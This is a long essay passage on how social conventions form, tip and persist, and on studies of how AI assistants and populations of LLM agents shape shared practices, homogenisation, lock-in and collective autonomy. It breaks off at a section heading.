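The same method can leave everyone worse off. If the office starts with short messages and a notice leads people to expect more than 60 per cent of messages to be long, they will all switch to long messages and each lose a point. Even if Ana knows that short messages were better for everyone, she will still do best to write long ones, because she would get 0 if she switched back alone.

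The notice can work without convincing everybody. Suppose people decide each morning based on what the office did the day before. If 30 per cent believed the notice and wrote short messages, the others have no reason to join them, and the 30 per cent will soon give up. But if 45 per cent did, short messages are now the better choice for everyone. The tipping point is 2/5, the share that must adopt a new practice before the rest find it best to follow.

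### When people have different thresholds

Real colleagues would not all switch at the same point. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In one example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. The first will riot even if nobody else does, the second will riot once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

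Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else has a threshold low enough to join, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens who watched a troublemaker, even though the two crowds share 99 of their 100 members. Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

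The general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60 per cent have joined, for example, the share taking part in the next period will be the share whose thresholds are 60 per cent or less. The process stops when these two shares are equal, or F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread of the thresholds, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, although the average threshold had not changed.

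People's choices depend on what they see as well as on what others do. Granovetter considers someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. With 48 of 100 people rioting, this person would stay out if they gave everyone equal weight. But if they know 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and friends count twice as much as strangers, they respond as if 63 out of 120 people were rioting, or 52.5 per cent, and they join. A feed that showed some people's actions more prominently than others' could have a similar effect even if no one new had acted.

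In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist Peyton Young (2015) models how such practices change over long periods. The people in his models see only a sample of what others have done recently, and they usually choose the best response to it. Occasionally they do something else, out of inattention, curiosity or an unusual belief. Under these assumptions, a practice tends to last a long time, even when circumstances change, and then give way suddenly. Foot binding was a norm in China for centuries but disappeared almost entirely within a generation. Groups that have little contact may also settle on different practices by chance, even if their members are much alike.

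Young also describes an effect he calls compression. When people adjust to one another, their choices vary less than they would if each person responded only to their own circumstances. For instance, landowners and tenants often split the harvest equally, even on land of very different quality. Uniform behaviour is therefore weak evidence that people have the same tastes.

Some conventions also survive occasional deviations better than others. In the office game, more than 2/5 of people must deviate to overturn long messages, but more than 3/5 to overturn short ones. A run of accidental deviations is therefore more likely to move the office from long messages to short ones than the reverse, and over a very long period the office will mostly use short messages, the better convention.

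In *Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996), Young proves a general result of this kind for games in which people get nothing unless their choices match. He illustrates it with property in marriage. If one partner owns everything, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 1, while joint ownership gives each 3. When men own everything, women do better to propose joint ownership if they expect more than a quarter of men to accept it, since at exactly a quarter both choices have an expected payoff of 3/4. To move away from joint ownership, one side would have to expect more than 3/8 of the other side to give up its property. Joint ownership is therefore harder to dislodge and becomes the most common arrangement in the long run. This change does not require the people who deviate to organise or even to want a new convention.

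This result is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on what people earn when their choices do not match. Suppose Ana gets 2 for a long message however her colleague writes, since nobody is offended by too much courtesy, but still gets 0 for a short message to someone who writes at length. Short messages still earn 3p, so they are now better only when p is more than 2/3. Everyone would still be better off if they all wrote briefly, but long messages are now the safe choice and the harder convention to overturn. Young's later article shows that in simple two-option games of this sort, the long-run process favours the safe choice even when another convention would be better for everyone, though this process may take longer than anyone's career.

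### Norms, disapproval and hidden preferences

People drive on the same side of the road as everyone else to avoid a crash, so nobody has to punish them into doing it. Other practices require people to act against their immediate interests, and these depend on disapproval. To explain them, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow if they have both. On this account, a norm can exist even when few people obey it, as long as enough people would obey it if they had the right expectations.

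Duelling shows how strongly people's choices can depend on how they expect others to judge them. Jindani and Young cite an estimate that more than a third of duels in early nineteenth-century France ended in a death. Duelling was generally illegal and the Church condemned it, but men still fought, largely because they feared losing their peers' respect if they refused. If a man had read that half of all gentlemen now refused to fight, he would have changed his mind about what others would do, but he might still have expected them to despise him for refusing.

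He could also have been wrong about that, because people who fear disapproval often hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. It goes further than following a convention. Ana can write a long message because she expects one back without misrepresenting anything, but she would be falsifying her preference if she told her colleagues that she enjoyed writing it when she didn't.

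*Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part in them. People hid their dislike of their governments, which misled others about how likely an uprising was to succeed. Governments that many people privately despised therefore looked invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition could grow very quickly, because each person who spoke out made it safer for the next, as in Granovetter's crowd. Public behaviour before the revolutions gave little sign of the desire for change that seems obvious in hindsight. A system that inferred people's preferences from their public behaviour would likewise miss the preferences they hid.

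People who hide their preferences for long may lose them. Living Economics, an educational website, describes how people may lose or abandon a private belief as the information available in public changes. Someone who never hears an objection to a practice may eventually lose their own. This would be a real change in preference that began with people's expectations.

### Following private advice

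So far, each person has had to guess what the others will do. A mediator can help by telling each person how to act. If everyone does best to follow the advice as long as the others follow theirs, the result is a correlated equilibrium. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates it with a game in which two people each choose whether to yield or press on:

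| | Second player yields | Second player presses on |
|---|---|---|
| First player yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First player presses on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players yield, each gets 6 but is tempted to press on and get 7. Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player always presses on and gets 7, while the other always yields and gets 2. In the third, each player yields at random two-thirds of the time and gets 4⅔ on average.

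Now suppose that a mediator draws one of the first three outcomes, (6, 6), (2, 7) or (7, 2), with equal probability. It tells each player only their own part. If both obey, each gets (6 + 2 + 7) ÷ 3 = 5 on average, which is more than the 4⅔ they would get by choosing at random for themselves. Each player also does best to obey:

- **A player told to press on** knows that the other has been told to yield. Obeying pays 7 and yielding would pay 6.
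- **A player told to yield** knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to press on. Obeying pays (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 on average, and pressing on would pay (7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.5.

The arrangement works only because the advice is private. If the mediator announced both players' advice, then whenever it told both to yield, each would know the other was going to yield and would press on.

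Aumann proved a broader result that does not require an actual mediator. If people start from the same estimates of probability, and it is common knowledge that each does the best they can with the information they have, their choices will form a correlated equilibrium. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have argued that many conventions work this way. At a crossing, for example, drivers use a traffic light to coordinate instead of always giving way to the same road.

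Suppose a navigation app sends some drivers along the ring road and others through the centre, and tells each driver only their own route. If the others follow their instructions, Ana may do best to follow hers, even though she cannot see the overall pattern. She is not being deceived, and she is free to take another road. Real apps, however, may not meet Aumann's conditions.

But the arrangement can be unfair even though she is free to disobey. In Aumann's game, a mediator could always tell the first player to press on and the second to yield. The second player would get 2 every time instead of an average of 5, but would still do best to obey, because pressing on would get them 0. Whoever designs the mediator can therefore choose who benefits, and each person will still individually have a good reason to obey.

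Skyrms also describes a weaker arrangement, which he calls a quasi-convention. People may do best to decide in advance to follow whatever advice they get, but then receive advice they would rather ignore. He expects quasi-conventions to be less stable than ordinary conventions. For example, a driver who has found a navigation app useful for months might still want to ignore it when it sends them on a detour.

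### Objections to the game-theoretic account

Gilbert thinks that Lewis leaves out the most important feature of conventions, which is that people hold one another to them. In her view, a convention is a principle that members of a group jointly accept, and this joint commitment gives them obligations to one another. If two people are travelling together and one walks off alone, the other is entitled to complain, which would not be true of strangers who happened to share a seat on a train. Gilbert also thinks a convention can outlast the behaviour, whereas Lewis requires nearly everyone to conform. For example, a circle of friends may still have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner even if few of them do it.

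Lewis had already answered part of this. He argued that a person who breaks an existing convention acts against their own preferences and other people's, so others will tend to blame them. Gilbert replies that this shows only that conventions often become norms, and that people could follow one of Lewis's conventions without thinking that anyone ought to follow it.

Each account fits part of what happens in Ana's office. Gilbert's account can explain why a colleague might feel entitled to complain about a curt reply. But nobody there seems to have accepted a principle that messages should be long. Long messages spread as people began to use assistants, and Lewis's account can explain why they persist without such a principle. Gilbert later granted that Lewis's account may explain some practices well.

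Amadae (2011) takes the criticism further in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, arguing that Lewis reduces every norm to the satisfaction of preferences. People who reason as Lewis describes would break a rule whenever it served them, but many people follow a rule because they think it is the right one. Someone who counts a pile of coins correctly is following the rules of counting, whether or not they gain from the answer. If this is right, the payoffs in the office game leave out an important motive. Some of Ana's colleagues may write courteously because they think they owe people courtesy, and no notice about what others do would change that.

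The philosopher Andrei Marmor doubts that every convention solves a coordination problem. Some, which he calls constitutive conventions, help define the activity itself. The rule that bishops move diagonally is part of what makes the game chess, and it didn't solve a problem people had before chess existed. Changing a constitutive convention may mean losing the activity, which isn't a risk when everyone switches from driving on the right to driving on the left. If people came to expect AI assistants to write all letters of condolence, they might still exchange letters, but the letters would no longer serve their original purpose.

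Marmor has also claimed that a person cannot have a convention with themselves, because coordination problems arise from not knowing what other people will do, and people know what they have done. In *Convention for One*, Cailin O'Connor (2026) disagrees, because people forget. One of her examples is Kate, who sometimes takes a pill during the night and cannot remember in the morning whether she did. She starts tipping the bottle over as a signal to her later self. An upright bottle could have meant the same thing, so the choice is as arbitrary as which side of the road people drive on. Another is Banin, who could learn either of two programming languages for his research. After trying one, he sticks with it, because each new project is easier in a language he already knows.

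O'Connor accepts that some of these cases are borderline, and that a critic may define conventions as social. She also expects personal conventions to be generally less stable, because only one person has to change. Banin's is an exception, since learning a new language would take him a long time. Personal conventions can also spread. A few people may choose a language because it is currently easier to learn, and their habits may later determine what a whole workplace uses.

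Other critics doubt that people who follow a practice are usually thinking about one another. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu held that people mostly act from dispositions acquired through long experience, without calculating or consulting rules. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent. They may copy it because they want to fit in, because it has worked before, or because they cannot think of anything else. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members follow a convention without knowing of any alternative, so Lewis's requirement of common knowledge cannot be right for them.

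These critics are probably right about most everyday conduct, and Young already accepts much of their point, since his models assume that people have little information and respond only to the recent past. Still, it matters whether expectations or habits keep a practice going. In the early 1960s, the United States changed its pension rules so that people who retired at any age from 62 to 65 could expect about the same total benefits. Young reports that retirements still peaked at 65 until well into the 1990s. Some people may have been waiting to retire with their friends, but he thinks many treated 65 as the normal age. If Ana's colleagues write long messages because they consider them normal, telling them that half the office has stopped might have little effect, while changing the length of the drafts their assistant offers could change the practice within a week.

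## How do AI systems change the practices a group shares?

If all the AI assistants in an office began to suggest shorter drafts, everyone's messages would soon be shorter and more alike. The workers might still differ as much as before when they talked or wrote without help, and the office might still be able to return to its old style. People often confuse the claims that a group's outputs are more alike, that its members are more alike, and that it can no longer change its practices. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing texts or choices. To test the second, they need to observe people away from the software, and to test the third, they need to see what happens when some members try something else.

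### Popularity that people can see

An experiment that changes a few people's feeds cannot show how a whole group would have developed under a different system. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this problem by letting several groups develop separately from the same starting point. They built a music website, now known as Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

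In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among people who saw no counts, and success was harder to predict. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* repeats an example from Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, of a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another. Songs that were popular among people who saw no counts rarely did badly, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Watts attributes this to early luck, since a song with a few early downloads attracted more.

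The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In one, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much as a simple recommender system would rank them. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable with the ranked list. Some of this difference may have come from people starting at the top of the page, regardless of what they thought of other visitors' taste.

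A platform could also display false download counts. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, inverted the songs' popularity so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered. Unlike Ana's colleagues after the false notice, a listener who ignores the chart and plays a better song benefits whatever everyone else does.

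Within each Music Lab world, people's choices became more alike, while the worlds became more different from each other. Someone who saw only one world might have concluded that teenagers simply agreed about music. The researchers did not test what people liked after they left the site, so the experiment is evidence about their choices, not about whether their tastes changed. Participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

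### How a minority can overturn a convention

People who follow a convention gain by matching each other, which should make it harder to change than the song choices at Music Lab. Nobody there was paid for choosing the same song as someone else. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many people it takes to change a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and asked each to name it. Both people earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants did not know the size of their group, but every group soon settled on one name.

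The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. When confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name spread.

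The tipping point can be as low as a quarter of the group because people judge by the partners they have met recently. Both names pay the same, so someone who could see the whole group would switch only if more than half of it used the new one. Centola and colleagues modelled people who remember about 12 interactions and choose the name that would have paid best in them. If 25 per cent of possible partners use the new name, the chance that most of a person's last 12 partners used it is about 1 in 70. If only 15 per cent use it, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely, and above the tipping point people switch to the new name faster than others switch back.

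Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Their participants had a financial reason to match and no attachment to a name they had learned minutes earlier. In the model, longer memories raise the tipping point, and a preference for the existing convention raises it only slightly. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point.

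The confederates needed only persistence, not special authority or wealth. Centola and colleagues compare them to people paid by governments to pose as ordinary social media users. AI agents could do the same job without tiring or changing position, but we can't infer from this how real users would respond to them.

### Populations made up entirely of AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeated this kind of experiment with AI agents instead of people, so the results are about how language models affect one another.

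In most trials, 24 copies of the same model played a "naming game". Two agents at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions and was told to maximise its own points. The instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model took longer.

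Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no detectable preference for them. The researchers traced how this happened in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents built on the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first move, which is consistent with chance. They treated the letters differently once they had some history:

- An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time.
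- An agent with the mirror-image history, in which it had played Q and met M, then played M and met Q, chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time.

An agent that treated the letters the same way would have produced the same figure in both cases. By their third move, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time overall. Later agents therefore encountered M more often, succeeded with it more, and chose it more often. A company that tested agents individually, with no history, would have found nothing wrong.

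The tipping point also varied widely. Ashery and colleagues started with populations that all agreed on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other. In one model, 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) was enough to overturn the less favoured letter. In another, overturning the more favoured letter took a 67 per cent majority. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a run closer to the human result, in which six committed agents among 24 overturned a convention in 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent.

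Critics objected that the models might only be reproducing descriptions of such games from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answer that they deliberately chose a standard game to compare AI agents with people, and that calling the agents' choices trivial overlooks how the population behaves. The reply is more convincing about the collective bias than about the agreement. A model could have learned from its training data that players of this game end up agreeing, but that would not explain why the agents agreed on M.

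Population size also affects whether separate groups adopt the same convention. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses simulations by Flint and colleagues, who measured how often each model chose each word and then used those probabilities to simulate much larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In Music Lab, by contrast, identical worlds reached different results. If groups converged as they did in these simulations wherever many copies of one model interacted, separate groups would end up with the same practice, and nobody could learn from a group that had done things differently.

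Groups of people may also develop collective biases. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, a review by Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), describes experiments in which large groups of people invented categories for unfamiliar things. Weak individual biases were enough to predict which categories the groups would settle on, although individuals varied a great deal. But a population of identical models has one set of biases, and a company can change those biases in every model with an update.

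### When people and AI agents form a convention together

Experiments with groups of people and AI agents are more relevant to a workplace like Ana's. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put students from Chinese universities in groups of 24 with different shares of AI agents. For 40 rounds, members described the same abstract shape in one English sentence to a random partner. People earned more when their description was closer in meaning to their partner's. They knew that some partners might be AI but not which ones. The table shows how similar the final descriptions were across each group, compared with the all-human group.

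| AI agents in the group | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | Baseline |
| 12.5% | 21 | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 | 23% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 15% lower |
| 75% | 6 | 4% higher |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, while larger numbers got in the way until the agents were a clear majority. The groups at the two ends of the table agreed about equally well, but on different descriptions of the shape. With few agents, people's descriptions prevailed, typically using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 75 per cent agents, the group used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The agents began with similar descriptions and changed them little, which gave people a stable target. When agents made up one-third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the reverse.

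People in groups with more agents also agreed less with the final description, even though they had adopted it as a convention. People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from AI, except in the group where agents were the majority.

These results are suggestive at best, because Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each share of agents. Music Lab showed how far identical groups can diverge by chance, so the dip in the middle of the table might not appear in another set of groups. The group with the most agents had only six people. The model the agents use also matters. When a third of the group ran on a smaller model, the dip disappeared, apparently because that model did not describe the shape consistently enough to pull people towards its description.

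Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found that people paired with AI often fail to develop a convention. They used a 50-turn game in which one partner described a shape and the other tried to pick it out of a grid. Pairs of people improved from 81 per cent correct to 93 per cent, while their descriptions shrank from about 20 words to 6. Pairs of AI systems, both running OpenAI's GPT-5, improved from 56 per cent to 99 per cent, but still used 56 words per description. Mixed pairs started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70 per cent. People would suggest a short name such as "the ice skater", and the AI often did not adopt it. Telling the model to write short, humanlike descriptions made its messages as brief as people's, but mixed pairs remained less accurate than pairs of people.

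The difference between the two experiments probably comes from what each one rewarded. Chen and colleagues paid people for sounding like their partner, so participants could earn money by copying words they found unhelpful. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, players had to understand each other. Office staff who must match an AI assistant's style might therefore adopt its habits quickly, while people who need to explain something to each other would have more reason to keep their own words.

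### When everyone gets suggestions from the same source

Most people who use an assistant never see what it suggests to anyone else, so similar suggestions could make their work more alike without any of them trying to match. In an early experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024, people who could use story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but that resembled one another more. In *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, cites a later systematic review that found the same pattern. People working with AI did better on creative tasks than people working alone, but their ideas were significantly less diverse.

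Each writer in such an experiment may be right to accept the help, because the loss of variety appears only when someone compares the stories. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) similarly found that scientists who used AI tools published more and received more citations, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Shared suggestions may not have caused this narrowing, since scientists have reason to use AI on subjects that already have plenty of data.

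Other studies have found ways to keep or increase variety. The Behavioural Insights Team describes research in which a model listed 100 ideas, made them bolder and more different from each other, and then described them in full. These were nearly as diverse as ideas from groups of people. It also cites a study of Go players, who adopted more novel strategies after seeing AI make moves that no human had considered. Go players can test an unfamiliar move by playing it, whereas a writer who has a workable plot has less reason to look for another. Whether AI narrows a practice therefore depends partly on how people use it and on what they gain by being different.

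News reports can easily overstate the evidence, as coverage of AI in customer service shows. A paper in the journal *AI & Society* proposes a framework for "robotoid humanness", the idea that customers who deal with humanlike machines come to feel most fluent or correct when they behave in ways that suit the machine. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* presents this as a research finding. But the paper only offers a hypothesis that people become more alike, and doesn't measure whether they do. Tangermann, who covered the paper in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (August 2026), acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework in the real world.

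The evidence about the employees on the other side of the conversation is better. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) summarises a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,179 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Less skilled workers began to communicate more like highly skilled ones. They solved more problems, and customers were happier, while the most skilled workers gained little. This is also homogenisation, but of a kind that most customers would welcome. The workers could see the suggestions as they wrote, so the similarity of their messages does not show how they would have written without help.

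Speech is a better test than writing of whether people themselves have changed, because people cannot paste AI-generated text into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed about 737,000 hours of podcasts, using software to select spontaneous conversations. They looked for words that ChatGPT used much more often than people did, such as "delve". They compared each word's use with that of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

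Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than the comparison predicted (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63). The share was about 30 per cent higher than predicted in education and business podcasts and slightly lower in sports podcasts, though the education result was not quite statistically significant. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight became less so. The podcast data cannot show whether speakers picked up these words directly from ChatGPT or from other people who had.

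An experiment with 496 people shows that direct contact with a chatbot can be enough to change the words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But they tested people only minutes later, and a choice between "mug" and "cup" does not affect what anyone believes or values.

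This is good evidence that AI can change how people speak when they are not using it. It is weaker evidence that people have become more alike, because a word can become more common without people's overall vocabulary becoming less varied. By the end of the data, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had also fallen to 15 per cent below the comparison. The decline began around the time OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, free to use, when many people had also learned to see the word as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

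### When early habits become hard to change

An office that has built much of its work around an AI assistant may not be able to drop it as easily as a speaker can drop a word. The Behavioural Insights Team describes how this dependence could develop in stages. People start by trying AI on small tasks such as drafting emails. If it helps, they use it routinely and move on to more important tasks, often without more supervision. Colleagues then begin to expect the results, and organisations adapt their procedures and training to them. Even if a better alternative exists by then, people prefer what they know and changing has become expensive. Economists call it path dependence when early choices narrow later ones in this way, and lock-in when leaving the path has become very costly.

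Suppose a rival assistant would save each of Ana's colleagues an hour a month. While the office is still experimenting, switching would take each of them two hours, which they would recover in two months. Two years later, the office has templates, training courses and client procedures designed for its current assistant, so switching would take each of them 30 hours, which they would recover in two and a half years. A manager who plans one year ahead would now reject the rival, even though it is as good as it was before.

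The Behavioural Insights Team warned in 2025 that the next 6 to 18 months would be decisive. It cited a 2024 Microsoft survey in which 75 per cent of knowledge workers said they used generative AI, and nearly half of those users had started within the previous six months. These figures show rapid adoption, but not that people would find it hard to stop or change. To support that claim, the team relies on comparisons with earlier technologies, such as smartphones and the QWERTY keyboard, which it says has survived although more efficient layouts exist. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the QWERTY example, arguing that the evidence for a much better layout is poor. If they are right, people may have kept QWERTY because changing would have gained them little.

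To establish lock-in, researchers would need to offer groups that had adopted an assistant at different times a clearly better alternative, and see whether the early adopters were less able to switch. The studies of homogenisation did not attempt this. Centola and colleagues found that a determined minority can overturn a convention that everyone follows, but their groups had followed the convention for only minutes and had no procedures to rebuild when it changed.

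The use of "delve" has declined, but it is unclear whether speakers chose to change the habit. They may have noticed it and dropped it, or they may have heard the word less because newer models used it less. If newer models caused the decline, their supplier could change the practice easily, but the people who shared it may not have been able to change it themselves.

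## When does a group lose control of its own practices?

A group loses control of a practice when its members can no longer notice, contest and revise it. Philosophers disagree about what a group's autonomy consists of, so they also disagree about which changes count as losses.

### Three accounts of collective autonomy

On the simplest account, a group's autonomy is the sum of its members' autonomy, so a shared practice is a problem only if it makes somebody less autonomous, for example by removing options that Raz would think they need. This account avoids treating an office as something separate from the people in it. But it implies that if each of Ana's colleagues gladly chose to use an assistant, the resulting style of correspondence involves no loss of autonomy, even though nobody chose that style or can change it alone.

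Other philosophers hold that a group can itself be an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes Christian List's view that this is true of suitably organised groups, such as firms, courts and states. List and Philip Pettit have shown why a group's judgements can't always be a simple tally of its members' judgements. Suppose three managers at Ana's firm agree to buy a new assistant only if it is both accurate and private. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only accurate, and one thinks it is only private. A majority then thinks it is accurate and a majority thinks it is private, but a majority votes against buying it. To act consistently, the firm needs a way to resolve this, such as voting separately on accuracy and privacy and letting those votes settle the decision.

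On this account, a group loses autonomy if it can no longer form and act on a view of its own. This might happen to the firm if its managers kept voting but took all their reasons from one AI assistant. The account applies less well to English speakers or podcasters, who share practices but have no procedure for deciding anything together.

The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis held that every society creates its own laws, traditions and ways of behaving. He called a society autonomous if its people know this and deliberately remake these institutions, and heteronomous if they attribute them to an outside authority, such as God, their ancestors or historical necessity. Ana's office would be heteronomous in this sense if the staff came to think that professional messages simply are long, or that AI had made long messages inevitable. They could be content and still have lost some control over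 their own practices.

Castoriadis's account fits shared practices best, but it is demanding. Few people think of their grammar or table manners as things they could change, and an office that reconsidered every habit would get little work done. A more reasonable standard is that people can question a practice when they have a reason to, and can change it if enough of them agree.

### A bad result that everyone chose

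Suppose 100 writers can all use the same assistant. Each writer who uses it gains 2, because it saves time. But the assistant makes their work more alike, and each writer's use costs all 100 of them 0.03 in lost variety. If n of the other writers use it, the remaining writer can expect:

- with the assistant: 2 − 0.03 × (n + 1)
- without it: −0.03 × n

Each person is better off by 1.97 if they use the assistant, whatever the others do. But if all 100 use it, each ends up with 2 − (0.03 × 100) = −1, compared with 0 if nobody had used it.

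This problem is harder to solve than the long messages in Ana's office. Her colleagues would switch to short messages if they expected enough others to do the same, but the writers would keep using the assistant even if they knew everyone else had stopped. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the study of such problems to the economist Mancur Olson's work on free-riding, in which people enjoy a shared benefit and leave others to provide it.

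The writers are worse off, but that alone does not mean they have lost autonomy. Suppose they have an association that collects these figures, debates them and votes to allow the assistant anyway. The association has governed badly, but the writers still control their own practices. Suppose instead that the association does nothing, and the supplier quietly varies the assistant's suggestions until the loss of variety disappears. Every writer is 2 better off than without the assistant, but the writers did not decide this and the supplier could reverse it next month.

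Whether the writers have lost autonomy depends on what they could do before and what they can do now. Each writer sees only their own drafts, which have improved, so the loss of variety may be hard to notice. If they do notice, an association that could enforce a ban would bring everyone back from −1 to 0. If the assistant's popularity had destroyed such an association, the writers would have lost collective autonomy as well as variety. But 100 freelancers who never had an association could not have controlled literary fashion before the assistant either, so they have suffered a collective harm without necessarily losing any power.

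### Nudges that nobody else can see

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025) that AI could weaken a society's ability to learn from experience. Koralus expects people to need AI agents to cope with increasingly complicated choices. A government or company that controls how those agents present the options can nudge whole populations in almost every part of life.

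Koralus draws on Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper for the idea of decentralised adaptive learning, in which many people try different things and respond to the results, as they do in markets and science. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance. A central nudge relies on somebody's current model of what works. An employer might enrol all its staff in a pension plan that invests in index funds, which could well be good for most of them. But if nearly everyone's savings went into such funds, the economy might change until the plan no longer suited them, and people who had never had to think about pensions would struggle to notice. An AI agent could create the same problem in many more decisions. If it steered people away from whatever its model ruled out, few of them would discover if the model was wrong.

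Tailoring nudges to individuals would avoid some of the harm of treating everybody alike, but Koralus thinks it would make the nudges harder to contest. Shoppers who all see a health warning on sugary drinks can argue about whether it belongs there, but if only some see it, they have no shared experience to argue about. In the extreme case, people share only a notice that their assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest", which Koralus considers as useless as a cookie banner.

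Cass Sunstein, who helped originate nudge theory, replies that the setting always influences people's choices, so nudges are inevitable. Koralus answers that this is like calling urban planning inevitable because people live in cities. Many old towns grew without a plan, as their inhabitants responded to local conditions. An arrangement that develops this way may keep adapting when a designed one does not.

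Koralus does not test whether AI agents reduce learning. He cites a reanalysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. He uses it against Sunstein, but it counts equally against the fear of mass nudging. The trial with the invented farms supports his argument better, because experts usually adopted whichever option their agent favoured. If one supplier's agent favoured the same method for every analyst, a profession might stop producing the comparisons that would reveal a better one. Competing agents would reduce this danger if they really differed, but models trained on the same data may not.

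### Predictions that make people more alike

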